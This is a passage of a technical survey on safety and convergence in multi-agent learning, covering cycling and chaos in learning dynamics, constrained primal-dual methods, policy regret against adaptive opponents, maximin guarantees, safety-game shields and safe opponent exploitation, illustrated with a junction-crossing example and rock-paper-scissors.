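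The recurrence theorem covers only players who forget nothing ($\alpha=0$), so it is consistent with convergence in near-zero-sum games when players do forget. Forgetting pulls each strategy back towards uniform play, which damps the cycle. The point where play settles need not be a Nash equilibrium.

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated the range of parameters in which learning reaches a unique fixed point in games with very many actions, and found that this range shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. When payoffs are positively correlated and memories are long, there are typically many fixed points, and the starting strategies determine which one the players reach. Some of the simulated runs looked chaotic for a long time before reaching a fixed point, so a short simulation can also make learning look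 chaotic when it would eventually settle.

Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, found chaos in games with just two players and two actions each. The chaos required both a cycle of best responses, as in matching pennies, and fast learning. Speed also mattered in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025), which simulates two equally large groups, one learning three times as fast as the other. The system converges when both rates are low and becomes unstable or chaotic as they rise together. Slowing the learners down is therefore worth trying, although the $xy$ example shows that it isn't always enough.

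The simulations show that a designer can't assume learning will converge. However, their games have no changing state, and random payoffs are a poor model of a team whose designers chose the rewards.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Results about particular algorithms leave open whether a better one would converge in every game. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that no continuous learning rule can do so if it is also deterministic and memoryless, meaning that the players' current mixed strategies alone determine their next ones.

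The theorem defines cycles broadly, using chain recurrent points, which are points the players can return to by following the rule with arbitrarily small nudges along the way. Every path eventually approaches the set of these points. By the theorem, in some game with two players and three actions each, no rule in the class has a chain recurrent set equal to the set of Nash equilibria. Under any rule in the class, some starting points in that game lead to a cycle or to a resting point that is not an equilibrium, or else the players leave an equilibrium they had reached.

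For topological reasons, continuous learning dynamics in this game can't converge to an equilibrium from every starting point. The equilibria form a closed loop, but the space of all strategies has no hole, so no continuous motion can bring the whole space onto the loop.

The theorem has several limits:

- It does not cover rules that use randomness or the history of play. Some random rules do converge to approximate equilibria.
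- The game is degenerate, meaning that its payoffs contain exact coincidences that almost all games lack. For every nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that works: choose one equilibrium in advance and move straight towards it.
- A second theorem concerns approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching. It holds for $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09 on payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, and it covers a set of games with positive measure, so exact coincidences are not needed. But it only rules out a chain recurrent set *equal* to the set of approximate equilibria. A rule that heads for one exact equilibrium also reaches an approximate one, and the theorem allows that.

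Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) narrow the result further in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. They point out that the result relies on a demanding definition of convergence, which treats all the equilibria in a connected set alike. If every path only has to end at some equilibrium, the straight-line rule works in every game, including degenerate ones.

To follow the straight-line rule, players must know which direction to move in. Biggar and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds any equilibrium lying on a given line. If players could compute the direction of each step efficiently, they could therefore find an equilibrium efficiently, which would imply P = PPAD. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium, and most researchers doubt that efficient algorithms exist for all of it. The paper proves similar results for a second family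 of convergent rules and for any rule with an efficiently computable measure of progress.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for every convergent rule whose steps are efficient to compute, even if it needs exponentially many steps. The conjecture is open, and they show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle it. No known rule with efficient steps is guaranteed to converge in every game, so an auditor who reads that an algorithm "converges to equilibrium" should check which games the claim covers.

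### Games in which learning converges

Several classes of game have positive convergence results. Reviews by Pangallo and colleagues and by Biggar and Papadimitriou cover most of these results, and Milionis and colleagues cover the optimistic methods for zero-sum games.

| Class of game | What converges |
|---|---|
| Potential games: a single function rises whenever any agent gains by changing its own policy | Policies reach an equilibrium under several learning rules |
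| Dominance-solvable games: repeatedly deleting inferior actions leaves one outcome | Policies reach that outcome |
| Supermodular games: a higher action by one agent makes higher actions more attractive to the others | Play narrows to the actions that survive repeated deletion |
| Two-player, two-action coordination games | Policies reach one of two pure equilibria if learning is responsive enough |
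| Two-player games in which one player has only two actions | Frequencies converge under fictitious play, but the actions may keep cycling |
| Two-player zero-sum games | Time averages under regularised learning; the policies themselves under optimistic methods |

Whether joint learning settles or cycles depends on the agents' incentives. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (2018) compares chain recurrent sets under the replicator dynamic and finds that they tend to be large where interests clash and small where they align. Shared cost limits complicate learning even when interests align, so constrained potential games need their own algorithms.

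Convergence alone doesn't make a system safe. The risk has to be checked both where learning settles and on the way there. The junction with the earlier rewards (1 for crossing alone, −2 for a conflict and 0 for waiting) is a potential game, because both vehicles' gradients point uphill on $p+q-3pq$. From almost any start, gradient learners end up with one vehicle always entering and the other always waiting, and conflicts stop. But if both vehicles run the same software from the same starting rate and follow their gradients exactly, each ends up entering with probability 1/3. The chance of conflict is then 1/9, above the limit of 0.10. If they start almost equal, at 0.195 and 0.200, and take very small steps, the chance of conflict peaks at about 0.104, also above the limit, before one of them gives way.

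### What a cycle does to a safety limit

Suppose two learners cycle so that their chance of conflict swings smoothly between 0.02 and 0.18 around a mean of 0.10. They exactly meet a limit of 0.10 on the average, but break the same limit about half the time if it applies to every iterate. If training stops at an arbitrary episode, the deployed policies are therefore as likely as not to exceed the limit. Adding up only the excesses gives about 25 expected conflicts above the limit per thousand episodes.

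A stricter training target wouldn't fix this unless the swing also shrank, because the swing spans 0.16 from top to bottom and there is only 0.10 between zero and the limit.

Averaging after training helps a little. The agents could pick one past episode at random and all use their policies from it, which gives an expected cost of 0.10. This method needs a shared random draw, which independent agents may not have, and on some days they would still drive with policies that have a cost of 0.18.

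### Making the last policy settle

Swings like this can occur with a single learner. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, treat a constrained Markov decision process as a zero-sum game in which the policy maximises the penalised reward and the multiplier minimises it. The oscillation of primal-dual methods is then a cycle between these two players. Ding and colleagues prove that two modified methods bring the policy itself to a near-optimal, near-feasible point.

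The regularised method adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic penalty on the multiplier, both with weight $\tau$. In the $xy$ example, a quadratic penalty on each variable has the same kind of effect:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-0.1\,(y_k+\tau x_k),\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+0.1\,(x_k-\tau y_k).$$

The squared distance is now multiplied by $(1-0.1\tau)^2+0.01$ at each step. With $\tau=0.1$ this is 0.9901, so the squared distance shrinks by about 1% per step instead of growing by 1%. Below about $\tau=0.05$ the spiral still grows. Regularisation usually moves the resting point, as forgetting does in Galla and Farmer's learners, but in this example both penalties pull towards the equilibrium, so the resting point does not move.

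The optimistic method instead uses the latest change in the gradient to predict the next gradient. In the $xy$ example, it replaces each gradient with twice the current one minus the previous one. With a step size of 0.1, the squared distance to the equilibrium also shrinks by about 1% per step in the long run, and the equilibrium does not move.

The regularised method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, to come within $\varepsilon$ of both the best reward and the limit. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ that is a million, times a constant that depends on the problem. The optimistic method needs only on the order of $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ updates, but its proof assumes that all optimal policies have the same state-visit frequencies and that every state is a possible starting state. Both proofs require that at least one policy satisfies the limit with a margin.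 If the designers also tighten the limit slightly, then after enough training the policy fully satisfies the original limit. Earlier policies may still exceed it, so this is not a per-iterate guarantee.

In an experiment with the same step size for all methods, a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating and its last policy violated the constraint. The regularised method oscillated at first, then settled within the constraint at a slightly lower reward. The optimistic method hardly oscillated and reached the highest reward. A fourth method, which adjusts the multiplier with a PID controller, was also steady, but its reward was much lower.

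These theorems cover one policy and one multiplier, and other learners would change the game while the method was converging. When independent agents have a coupled constraint, the saddle point that both methods are designed to approach may also not exist. In Alatur and colleagues' two-agent example, the Lagrangian has no saddle point because the primal and dual values differ.

### A bound that does not need convergence

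Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, avoid the question of convergence altogether. They study a mobile network in which each base station has an energy budget and each user has a budget for handovers, the switches from one station to another. Stations and users learn together, and a handover happens only if a user requests a different station and that station accepts. Every budget has a multiplier $\mu_i$, which changes once per episode. If $C_i(\theta_k)$ is the expected overspending on budget $i$ in episode $k$, then after $K$ episodes

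$$\Big[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}C_i(\theta_k)\Big]_+\le\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\beta\sqrt K},$$

where $\beta/\sqrt K$ is the step size of the multiplier and $\mu_{\max}$ is a bound on the multipliers that does not grow with $K$. Halving the bound takes four times as many episodes.

The proof uses the multiplier $\mu_i$ to track total overspending. Each episode raises $\mu_i$ by at least $\beta/\sqrt K$ times that episode's overspending, so if $\mu_i$ stays bounded, total overspending can't grow faster than $\sqrt K$. This argument doesn't require the policies to settle.

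The multiplier stays bounded under three conditions. Some policy must meet every budget with room to spare, costs must be bounded, and in every episode the agents' joint policy must come within a fixed error of maximising the penalised reward. The result depends most on the last condition, which assumes that agents learning at the same time stay close to the best joint policy for the current multiplier values. A larger error raises $\mu_{\max}$. The theorem also assumes that the multiplier updates use expected overspending, but the algorithm uses noisy samples.

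Like any average guarantee, the bound allows large swings between episodes, such as the alternation in Alatur and colleagues' example. It also leaves spending within an episode uncontrolled. The price of energy is constant from the first time slot to the last, so it penalises a given total equally whenever the station spends it. A station with enough energy for half the slots could run through the first half of the episode and have nothing left for the second. Jeong and colleagues compare this with virtual queues, which raise the price during the episode as spending runs ahead of schedule. If $\epsilon_Z$ bounds the time-averaged product of queue length and overspending, expected consumption in the first $n$ slots exceeds its proportional share by at most

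$$\sqrt{2(\epsilon_Z+C)\,n},$$

with $C$ a constant set by the energy cost and allowance per slot. The value of $\epsilon_Z$ depends on the learned policy, and Jeong and colleagues estimate it from experiments.

Neither kind of penalty keeps an individual run within budget, so Jeong and colleagues add a mask that shuts down a station when its remaining energy can't cover another slot and keeps a user with no handovers left at its last station. The mask enforces the budgets under any policy because it checks the remaining budget before each action. They switch it off during training so that the agents can learn from violations, which means the hard budgets apply only once the policies are in use.

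## Deciding what to assume about the other learners

How often the first vehicle may enter the junction depends on what we can assume about the second. The limit is still $pq\le0.10$. With no assumption, $q$ could be 1, so $p$ can be at most 0.10. If $q$ is 0.2 now and can't rise by more than 0.05 before the next episode, $p$ can be up to 0.40. If the second vehicle's owner has promised that $q$ will never exceed 0.2, $p$ can be up to 0.5. If the second vehicle always yields when the first one enters, the first can enter every time. Stronger assumptions allow better performance, but the guarantee may not hold if the assumption is false.

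Research on adaptive opponents has made this trade-off precise. It mostly concerns reward, measured by regret, and includes proofs that no learner can do well without some assumption.

### External regret and policy regret

Suppose a learner plays action $a_t$ in round $t$, its opponent plays $b_t$, and the learner receives $u(a_t,b_t)$. External regret compares the learner's total with the best fixed action against the moves the opponent actually made:

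$$R_{\text{ext}}=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a,b_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t).$$

Policy regret allows for the opponent's reaction. If $b_t^{(a)}$ is the move that the opponent would have made in round $t$ had the learner always played $a$, then

$$R_{\text{pol}}=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u\big(a,b_t^{(a)}\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t).$$

External regret and policy regret can differ, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the opponent plays grim trigger, cooperating until the learner first defects and then defecting forever. A learner that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of $T+4$ over $T$ rounds. No fixed action would have earned more against the moves the opponent made, so external regret is zero. But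 constant cooperation would have earned $3T$, because the opponent would have kept cooperating. Policy regret is therefore $2T-4$, or about 2 a round.

A learner that always cooperates has no policy regret but an external regret of $2T$, because defecting against an opponent that kept cooperating would have scored 5 a round. The two regrets add up to at least $2T-4$ whatever the learner does, so it can't keep both small.

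Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that external regret compares the learner with an impossible benchmark, in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of actions while the learner plays another. A learner can even lower its external regret by making the alternatives look bad, as a player who always defects does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, recall that when both players minimise external regret in this game, they end up defecting. Two tit-for-tat players earn three times as much under the paper's payoffs, even though their external regret grows linearly.

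An opponent that remembers only two rounds is enough to create the conflict between external regret and policy regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) construct one in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*. After playing the same action twice in a row, the learner earns ½ for playing it again and 1 for switching. If its last two actions differed, it earns 0. Always repeating one action is the best it can do, yet this gives it an external regret of ½ per round. Arora and colleagues also prove that the conflict disappears if both players use stable no-external-regret algorithms, such as multiplicative weights, whose strategies change little when the last few observations change. However, their measure of policy regret replaces only the last $m$ rounds of history, so it misses slower reactions.

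The safety radii calibrated on pedestrians' recorded walks share this flaw, because those walks were reactions to the car's old route.

Cost limits also make it harder to match the best choice in hindsight. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that when the environment's choices are arbitrary, a learner under an average limit can't in general match the best reward it could have earned within that limit had it known those choices in advance. Suppose the second vehicle enters with probability $q=0.2$ for a long time and then stays away for equally long. In the first half, the first vehicle must keep to $p=0.5$ because $q$ might never fall. In the second half, it can always enter, so its overall entry rate is 0.75. But $q$ averaged 0.10 over the whole period, so the first vehicle could have entered every time and still met the limit on average.

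### Conditions that make learning possible

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, ask when a learner can achieve low policy regret in a Markov game. In each episode, the learner chooses a policy $\pi^t$ and the opponent responds with a policy $f_t(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^t)$, which may depend on every policy the learner has used so far. They prove that efficient learning is impossible if the opponent has unbounded memory or changes how it responds over time, but possible if the opponent is memory-bounded, stationary and consistent.

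**Memory-bounded** means that the response depends only on the learner's last $m$ policies. Without this limit, an opponent could give low rewards forever if the learner starts with the policy it is most likely to choose in the first episode, and high rewards otherwise. If the learner chooses that policy with probability $p_1$, its expected policy regret grows in proportion to $p_1T$, even though its external regret is zero. A learner with many policies might have a small $p_1$, but the opponent could instead give high rewards after only one of the $N$ possible first policies. Any learner has some policy that it chooses first with probability at most $1/N$, and if the opponent rewards only that one, a learner with many policies is almost certain to get low rewards forever.

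The effect of limiting a player's memory depends on whether the limit covers its own moves as well as the learner's. Grim trigger requires unbounded memory of the learner's moves, but a player who also remembers its own moves can carry it out by looking back one round, cooperating if both players cooperated and defecting otherwise. After the learner defects once, the player keeps defecting because it remembers its own last defection. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues show that using one's own moves in this way can make low regret impossible even with a one-round memory. They therefore require the influence of old events to fade exponentially. If two histories share their last $L$ rounds, the probabilities of any action after them may differ by a factor of at most $1/(1-\gamma^{L+1})$, for some $\gamma<1$. With $\gamma=0.5$ and ten shared rounds, the probabilities may differ by at most about 0.05%.

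**Stationary** here means that the response function $f$ is the same in every episode. Otherwise, learning can be hard even against an opponent that ignores the learner. For example, the opponent might draw one of $L$ policies at random for each episode without revealing which. In the hardest such games, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes on the order of $(SA/L)^L/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With ten states, three actions, ten hidden policies and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about six million episodes, up to a constant factor.

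An opponent is **consistent** if, whenever two sequences of the learner's policies prescribe the same behaviour in some state at some step, it responds the same way to both there. An inconsistent opponent could reward exactly one policy and treat all the others alike, so that trying one reveals nothing about the rest. With two actions, four states and five steps, there are $2^{20}$ deterministic policies, more than a million. If the opponent is consistent and reacts only to the current policy, the learner only needs to learn 40 response distributions, one for each action in each state at each step.

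Nguyen-Tang and Arora give algorithms whose policy regret grows as $\sqrt T$ under all three conditions. When $m$ is greater than 1, the learner plays each new policy for $m-1$ episodes before collecting data, so that the opponent's response no longer depends on older policies. The learner must know an upper bound on $m$. The algorithms need few episodes but a lot of computation, because they search the whole set of policies.

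Consistency is the most questionable of the three conditions. Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that it is natural for self-interested opponents, but an opponent that plans ahead can violate it. For example, a driver's decision whether to approach a narrow bridge may depend on whether the oncoming vehicle will yield there a step later. If that vehicle changes only what it does at the bridge, the driver's best choice before the bridge can change too.

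*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) replaces consistency with a smoothness condition: small changes in the learner's policy cause only small changes in the opponent's response. Policy regret again grows as $\sqrt T$, the best possible rate. The learner chooses a policy using an optimistic model of the game and the opponent, and keeps that policy until the model fits the data much worse than the best alternative. Without this test, the learner could keep a bad policy for a constant fraction of all episodes. But the test only compares models within an assumed class, and the proof requires that class to contain the true model.

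### Ordinary learners can break the conditions

An opponent with a fixed response function and a short memory reacts, but it hardly learns. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) shows how easily a real learning rule falls outside such assumptions. Many algorithms rely on a fixed trial period that is long enough to judge any strategy. No fixed period is long enough when the partner uses fictitious play, because the trial needed grows with the length of the history. If the learner has played one action for 1,000 rounds, it may need to play another for just over 1,000 rounds before the partner switches to match it.

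This partner is at least forgiving, in that it eventually adapts to any action the learner sticks with. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that forgiveness is not enough. In a game where two players each earn 1 if they choose the same one of $N$ actions and 0 otherwise, every learning algorithm has some forgiving partner against which it earns less than the best fixed action would. With ten actions, the shortfall can be nearly 0.32 a round.

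In the proof, the partner starts by playing at random. If the learner tends to settle on one action, the partner waits until the learner has probably settled, then starts matching an action that the learner was unlikely to choose. If the learner keeps exploring, the partner predicts how long each trial will last and waits slightly longer before matching. Constructing this partner requires detailed knowledge of the learner's algorithm, and in some cases no computer program could do it. It is still unknown whether a computable learner can succeed against every computable, forgiving partner. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that partners adapt rationally, given some plausible belief about the learner.

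What the learner can observe also limits what designers can promise:

- If it can't see the opponent's actions, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, show that low external regret is statistically out of reach. The learner can still compete with the minimax value, the most it can secure against any opponent, with regret of order $K^{2/3}$ after $K$ episodes.
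- Seeing the actions isn't always enough. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, prove that external regret can still grow linearly for a number of episodes exponential in the episode's length. If the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, regret against the best policy that depends only on the current state and step falls to order $\sqrt K$. Revealed policies don't remove the lower bound for policy regret against inconsistent opponents, because they leave open how the opponent would have responded to something else.
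- A learner can benefit from a calm opponent without knowing in advance that it will be calm. The algorithm of Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, doesn't see the opponent's actions, but its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{LK}$ if the opponent changes policy $L$ times. For $K=10{,}000$ and $L=4$ that is 200, compared with 464 for $K^{2/3}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The benchmark here is the most that the learner could secure if the opponent were limited to the policies it actually used.

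### Choosing an assumption

Most of these results concern rewards, but designers of a safety guarantee must also choose what to assume about the other learners. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues suggest asking whether the other agents change slowly or abruptly, and whether they model the learner in return. For safety, it also matters who has to cooperate, whether anyone could tell if the assumption failed, and what kind of guarantee it supports.

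| Assumption | Who must cooperate | What can be observed to check it | Promise it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Nothing about the others' learning; only the physical model and the list of possible actions need checking | Per-trajectory, if a safe action always exists; often very cautious |
| Promised behaviour | Every agent that makes a promise | Single actions that break the promise, if they are visible; a promise about probabilities needs many observations | Per-trajectory, while all promises hold |
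| A common training procedure | All agents, usually through one designer | Code, parameters and training logs | Average or per-iterate for the team, until a member starts learning separately |
| A game with known structure | Nobody has to promise anything, but all must have the assumed incentives and a learning rule that the theorem covers | Reward functions, if available; actions reveal incentives only partly | Usually in the limit, at an equilibrium |
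| Bounded drift | All must change slowly enough, even without coordinating | Past changes in how often they take each action, after a delay | Average, with an error that grows with the variation budget; per-iterate if each single change has a known bound |
| A known learning rule | The others must keep using that rule | Predicted against actual changes in behaviour; easiest if their policies are visible | Average or in the limit, and only as reliable as the predictions |

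The required guarantee often rules out most of the assumptions in the table. If a single collision is unacceptable, a limit on drift doesn't help by itself, because a slowly changing driver can still collide. The designers then need either a shield that works against any behaviour or promises about individual actions. If an average limit is enough, they can choose among more assumptions, but even a small limit on average cost may be impossible to guarantee efficiently if the other learners can change their policies without restriction.

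Even when an assumption can be checked, the check may come too late. Suppose the first vehicle relies on $q=0.2$ and enters with probability 0.5 when $q$ jumps to 0.6. Even if it knows these are the only possible values and sees every choice the second vehicle makes, it needs about 12 episodes on average before the new data favour 0.6 by 100 to 1. In that time it can expect 3.6 conflicts, three times what the limit allows. Promises about single actions are easier to monitor, because one visible breach is enough to show that the promise was broken. Whatever the assumption, the vehicle also needs a fallback that doesn't depend on it, such as entering with probability 0.10, which meets the limit for every $q$.

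## Guarantees that hold whatever the others learn

The first vehicle's fallback of entering with probability 0.10 doesn't depend on predicting or trusting the second. Game theory generalizes this fallback in two ways. A maximin policy guarantees a minimum expected payoff, and solving a safety game gives rules that keep every run out of a set of forbidden states.

### The maximin value

An agent's maximin value is the highest expected payoff it can be sure of when the others choose their actions to make that payoff as low as possible:

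$$v=\max_{\pi}\min_{b}\,u(\pi,b).$$

Here $b$ is a joint action of all the other agents, and $u(\pi,b)$ averages over the agent's own random choices. A maximin policy $\pi^*$ is one that attains this value. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, $\pi^*$ gives each action probability 1/3. It wins, loses and ties with equal probability against any opposing action, so $v=0$. The agent needs to randomize because it can lose every round if it always plays the same action.

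Suppose the opponent learns by any method, with perfect memory and a copy of the agent's policy. In each round it must still choose an action $b_t$ before it sees the agent's random draw. Whichever action it picks, $u(\pi^*,b_t)\ge v$. If it randomises, the agent's expected payoff is an average of numbers that are all at least $v$. The expected total over $T$ rounds is therefore at least $Tv$. In a Markov game the same argument applies to whole episodes, with the others' policies in place of $b$.

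This proof needs only a correct payoff table and random draws that the opponent can't predict, so it doesn't depend on any estimate that could become outdated. McCracken and Bowling (2004) also point out in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* that designers can compute the policy in advance, which avoids an initial period of poor play while the agent builds a model of its opponent.

### The safety game

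A payoff floor concerns averages. To keep every single run out of forbidden states, designers can treat all the other agents as one adversary that may choose any physically possible combination of actions. They start with the set $W_0$ of all states that are not forbidden and shrink it repeatedly:

$$W_{k+1}=\{\,s\in W_k:\ \text{some action } a \text{ leads into } W_k \text{ for every } b\,\}.$$

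*GenSys* (2021) proves, for its version of this procedure, that $W_k$ is exactly the set of states from which the agent can stay safe for at least $k$ steps. When a stage removes nothing, the agent can stay in the remaining set forever, and no larger set has this property. According to *Games on Graphs* (2024), reaching this point in a finite game takes at most as many stages as there are states, and the agent can stay safe without remembering earlier moves.

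For example, take a vehicle that follows another along a lane divided into cells. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step it keeps its speed or changes it by 1, then moves that many cells. The vehicle in front may move forward or stop dead. A collision occurs if the number of free cells between them would fall below zero. The worst case is always that the front vehicle stops, so each stage only has to find the smallest gap from which braking works:

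| Speed | Gap needed in $W_0$ | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | $W_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

At speed 3 the vehicle can brake to 2 and will then cover two cells, so $W_1$ requires a gap of 2. But from a gap of 2 it would end the step at speed 2 with no gap, which $W_1$ excludes. $W_2$ therefore requires a gap of 3, and the next stage changes nothing.

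The final column defines a shield, which allows an action only if every possible result stays in the region. At speed 2 with a gap of 3, the vehicle may brake or hold its speed but not accelerate, because accelerating could leave it at speed 3 with no gap. A learner can explore freely within these limits.

The guarantee still holds if the front vehicle keeps learning. Learning changes which actions the front vehicle chooses and how often, but the calculation already covers every action on the list, in every order. It also covers a driver who knows the shield and is trying to cause a crash. The guarantee can fail if the physical model is wrong, for example because the brakes are worn, the distance sensor is faulty or an action is missing from the list. A missing action is more likely to matter when other agents are learning, because they may discover a manoeuvre that the designers never considered.

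Sometimes no safe region exists. If the front vehicle may also reverse one cell per step and the follower can't, each stage adds one cell to the gap that a stationary follower needs, until no state is left. *AbsSynthe* (2014) states more generally that in finite games, the environment can force a violation from any starting state outside the safe region. More training for the agent won't change that, so the designers have to change the physical system, accept a weaker guarantee or make assumptions about the other agents.

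A safe region can also be too small to be useful. Suppose a car from the next lane can pull in directly ahead just after the follower has moved. The follower must be ready for a gap of zero after every step, so it can never choose a speed above 1. At the unsignalled junction, a shield that guards against any possible behaviour by the second vehicle never lets the first one enter. Such a shield also rules out joint actions that would be safe if the agents coordinated.

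### Exploiting weak opponents

Against a weak opponent, a maximin policy can miss most of the available reward. If an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, always playing paper would earn $0.5-0.25=0.25$ a round, while the uniform policy earns zero. But always playing paper would lose 1 a round if the opponent switched to always playing scissors.

McCracken and Bowling allow a controlled departure. They call a policy $\varepsilon$-safe if

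$$u(\pi,b)\ge v-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } b.$$

Putting 10% of the weight on paper and 90% on the uniform policy gives rock, paper and scissors the probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. This policy earns an average of 0.025 a round against the rock-heavy opponent. It loses four times as much, 0.10 a round, against one that always plays scissors, so it is 0.10-safe.

A better 0.10-safe policy than this mixture starts from uniform play and moves 0.10 of the probability from scissors to paper. It plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.333, 0.433 and 0.233, and earns 0.05 a round with the same worst case. A small linear programme finds the best policy for a given $\varepsilon$.

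With a fixed $\varepsilon$, an opponent that catches on can take $\varepsilon$ from the agent every round forever. McCracken and Bowling's algorithm, Safe Policy Selection, therefore adjusts the allowance:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+f(t+1)+u(\pi_t,b_t)-v.$$

The allowance rises when the policy does better than $v$ against the opponent's actual move and falls when it does worse. Each round also adds a small amount $f(t)$, whose average tends to zero. The policy can't lose more than the current allowance in any round, so the allowance never becomes negative, and total expected losses never exceed the sum of the $f(t)$ terms. In rock-paper-scissors with $f(t) = 1/t$, that sum is about 7.5 after 1,000 rounds and 9.8 after 10,000.

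McCracken and Bowling added the algorithm to 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition. Fifteen scored significantly higher, and none scored significantly lower. All 24 finished with positive scores, compared with 19 of the originals. The program that played at random, and so could not lose in expectation, had ranked 20th of 25 in the original field.

The guarantee covers only the total, so single rounds can still be risky. An opponent could lose 50 points on purpose, wait until the allowance lets the agent play without restriction, and then win the points back, at most 1 per round.

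Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, removed the subsidy, so that the agent's expected total never falls below the maximin value over any finite number of rounds. The agent keeps a balance, which starts at zero, and risks no more than that balance (Jeary and Turrini, 2023, *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*). The balance grows through gifts, which are opponent strategies that lose something against one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent's equilibrium strategies are the same as its maximin policies.

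Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts because every strategy, including the rock-heavy one, earns exactly zero against the uniform policy. The balance therefore stays at zero, and the agent can never start exploiting. If the opponent had a fourth action that always lost 0.5, each use of it would cover the worst-case losses from five rounds of the 10% shift to paper.

These algorithms also require an exact equilibrium, which is infeasible to compute in large games such as full-scale poker. Jeary and Turrini make the method usable in such games by replacing the maximin value with the worst-case payoff of whatever fixed strategy the agent already has, but the resulting guarantee is only as good as that strategy.

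An agent can exploit an opponent without gifts if it is allowed a small expected loss that stays bounded over time. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, give an algorithm whose total expected loss relative to the maximin policy is at most 1, on costs scaled from 0 to 1, however long play continues. Against a fixed opponent that the agent can beat, the agent's winnings still grow in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$. The agent needs to see only its own cost in each round.

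The algorithm mixes the maximin policy with an ordinary learner, starting with a tiny weight on the learner. When it estimates from the data that some fixed policy would have beaten the maximin policy by a set margin, it doubles the learner's weight, restarts the learner and begins a new phase. The estimated loss in phase $k$ is at most $2^{k-1}$, and the algorithm leaves the phase only after gaining at least that much. By the start of phase $k$ it has therefore gained at least $1+2+\dots+2^{k-2}=2^{k-1}-1$, so its net estimated loss is at most 1.

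The switch can be slow. With the constants in the proof and a horizon of a million rounds, the algorithm would need about 925,000 rounds against the rock-heavy opponent to give the learner full weight. In experiments on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, it began strongly exploiting two of three weak opponents within 1,000 rounds and did slightly better than maximin play against the third.

The theorem requires the maximin policy to use every action with at least some probability $\delta$. Otherwise the agent could learn about an unused action only by taking a risk that the maximin policy never takes. If the condition fails, the agent can apply the method to only the actions the maximin policy uses, but it then misses any gains from the others.

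### Checking the policy before playing it

Most of these methods limit risk by how they construct the response. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, instead measure the risk of each finished policy before the agent plays it. The agent builds a cautious model of the opponent from observed frequencies and uses it to propose a policy. It then calculates how much more than the value of the game the best counter-strategy would win against that policy. If this excess is greater than a budget $\varepsilon_{\max}$, the agent discards the policy. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings but can't raise its expected loss above the budget.

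The calculation makes no assumption about the opponent, so the bound also holds against one that adapts and knows the agent's policy. Li and Huang tested this in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. One opponent played the best response to the agent's current policy in every hand. The worst hand had an expected loss of 0.0633 chips, exactly the calculated limit for that policy, whereas the same system without a budget lost an average of 1.79 chips a hand. Another opponent played badly at first, then punished the agent's attempt to exploit it. Against this opponent, the agent lost 0.009 chips a hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

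Against 24 scripted opponents, the method eventually gained 0.209 chips a hand, about 18% of what a player with perfect knowledge of each opponent could have won. A simpler method used the same opponent model but played a full best response to it half the time. It gained 0.227 chips a hand, but its worst policy could have lost 2.04 chips a hand. As in the rock-paper-scissors calculation, the way an agent moves away from the maximin policy matters as much as how far it moves.

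The main limitation was gathering enough evidence. Against opponents whose errors were small and spread over many decisions, 800 hands were enough to exploit only one of 12, and 5,000 hands were enough to exploit seven. The check also requires a game small enough to search completely.

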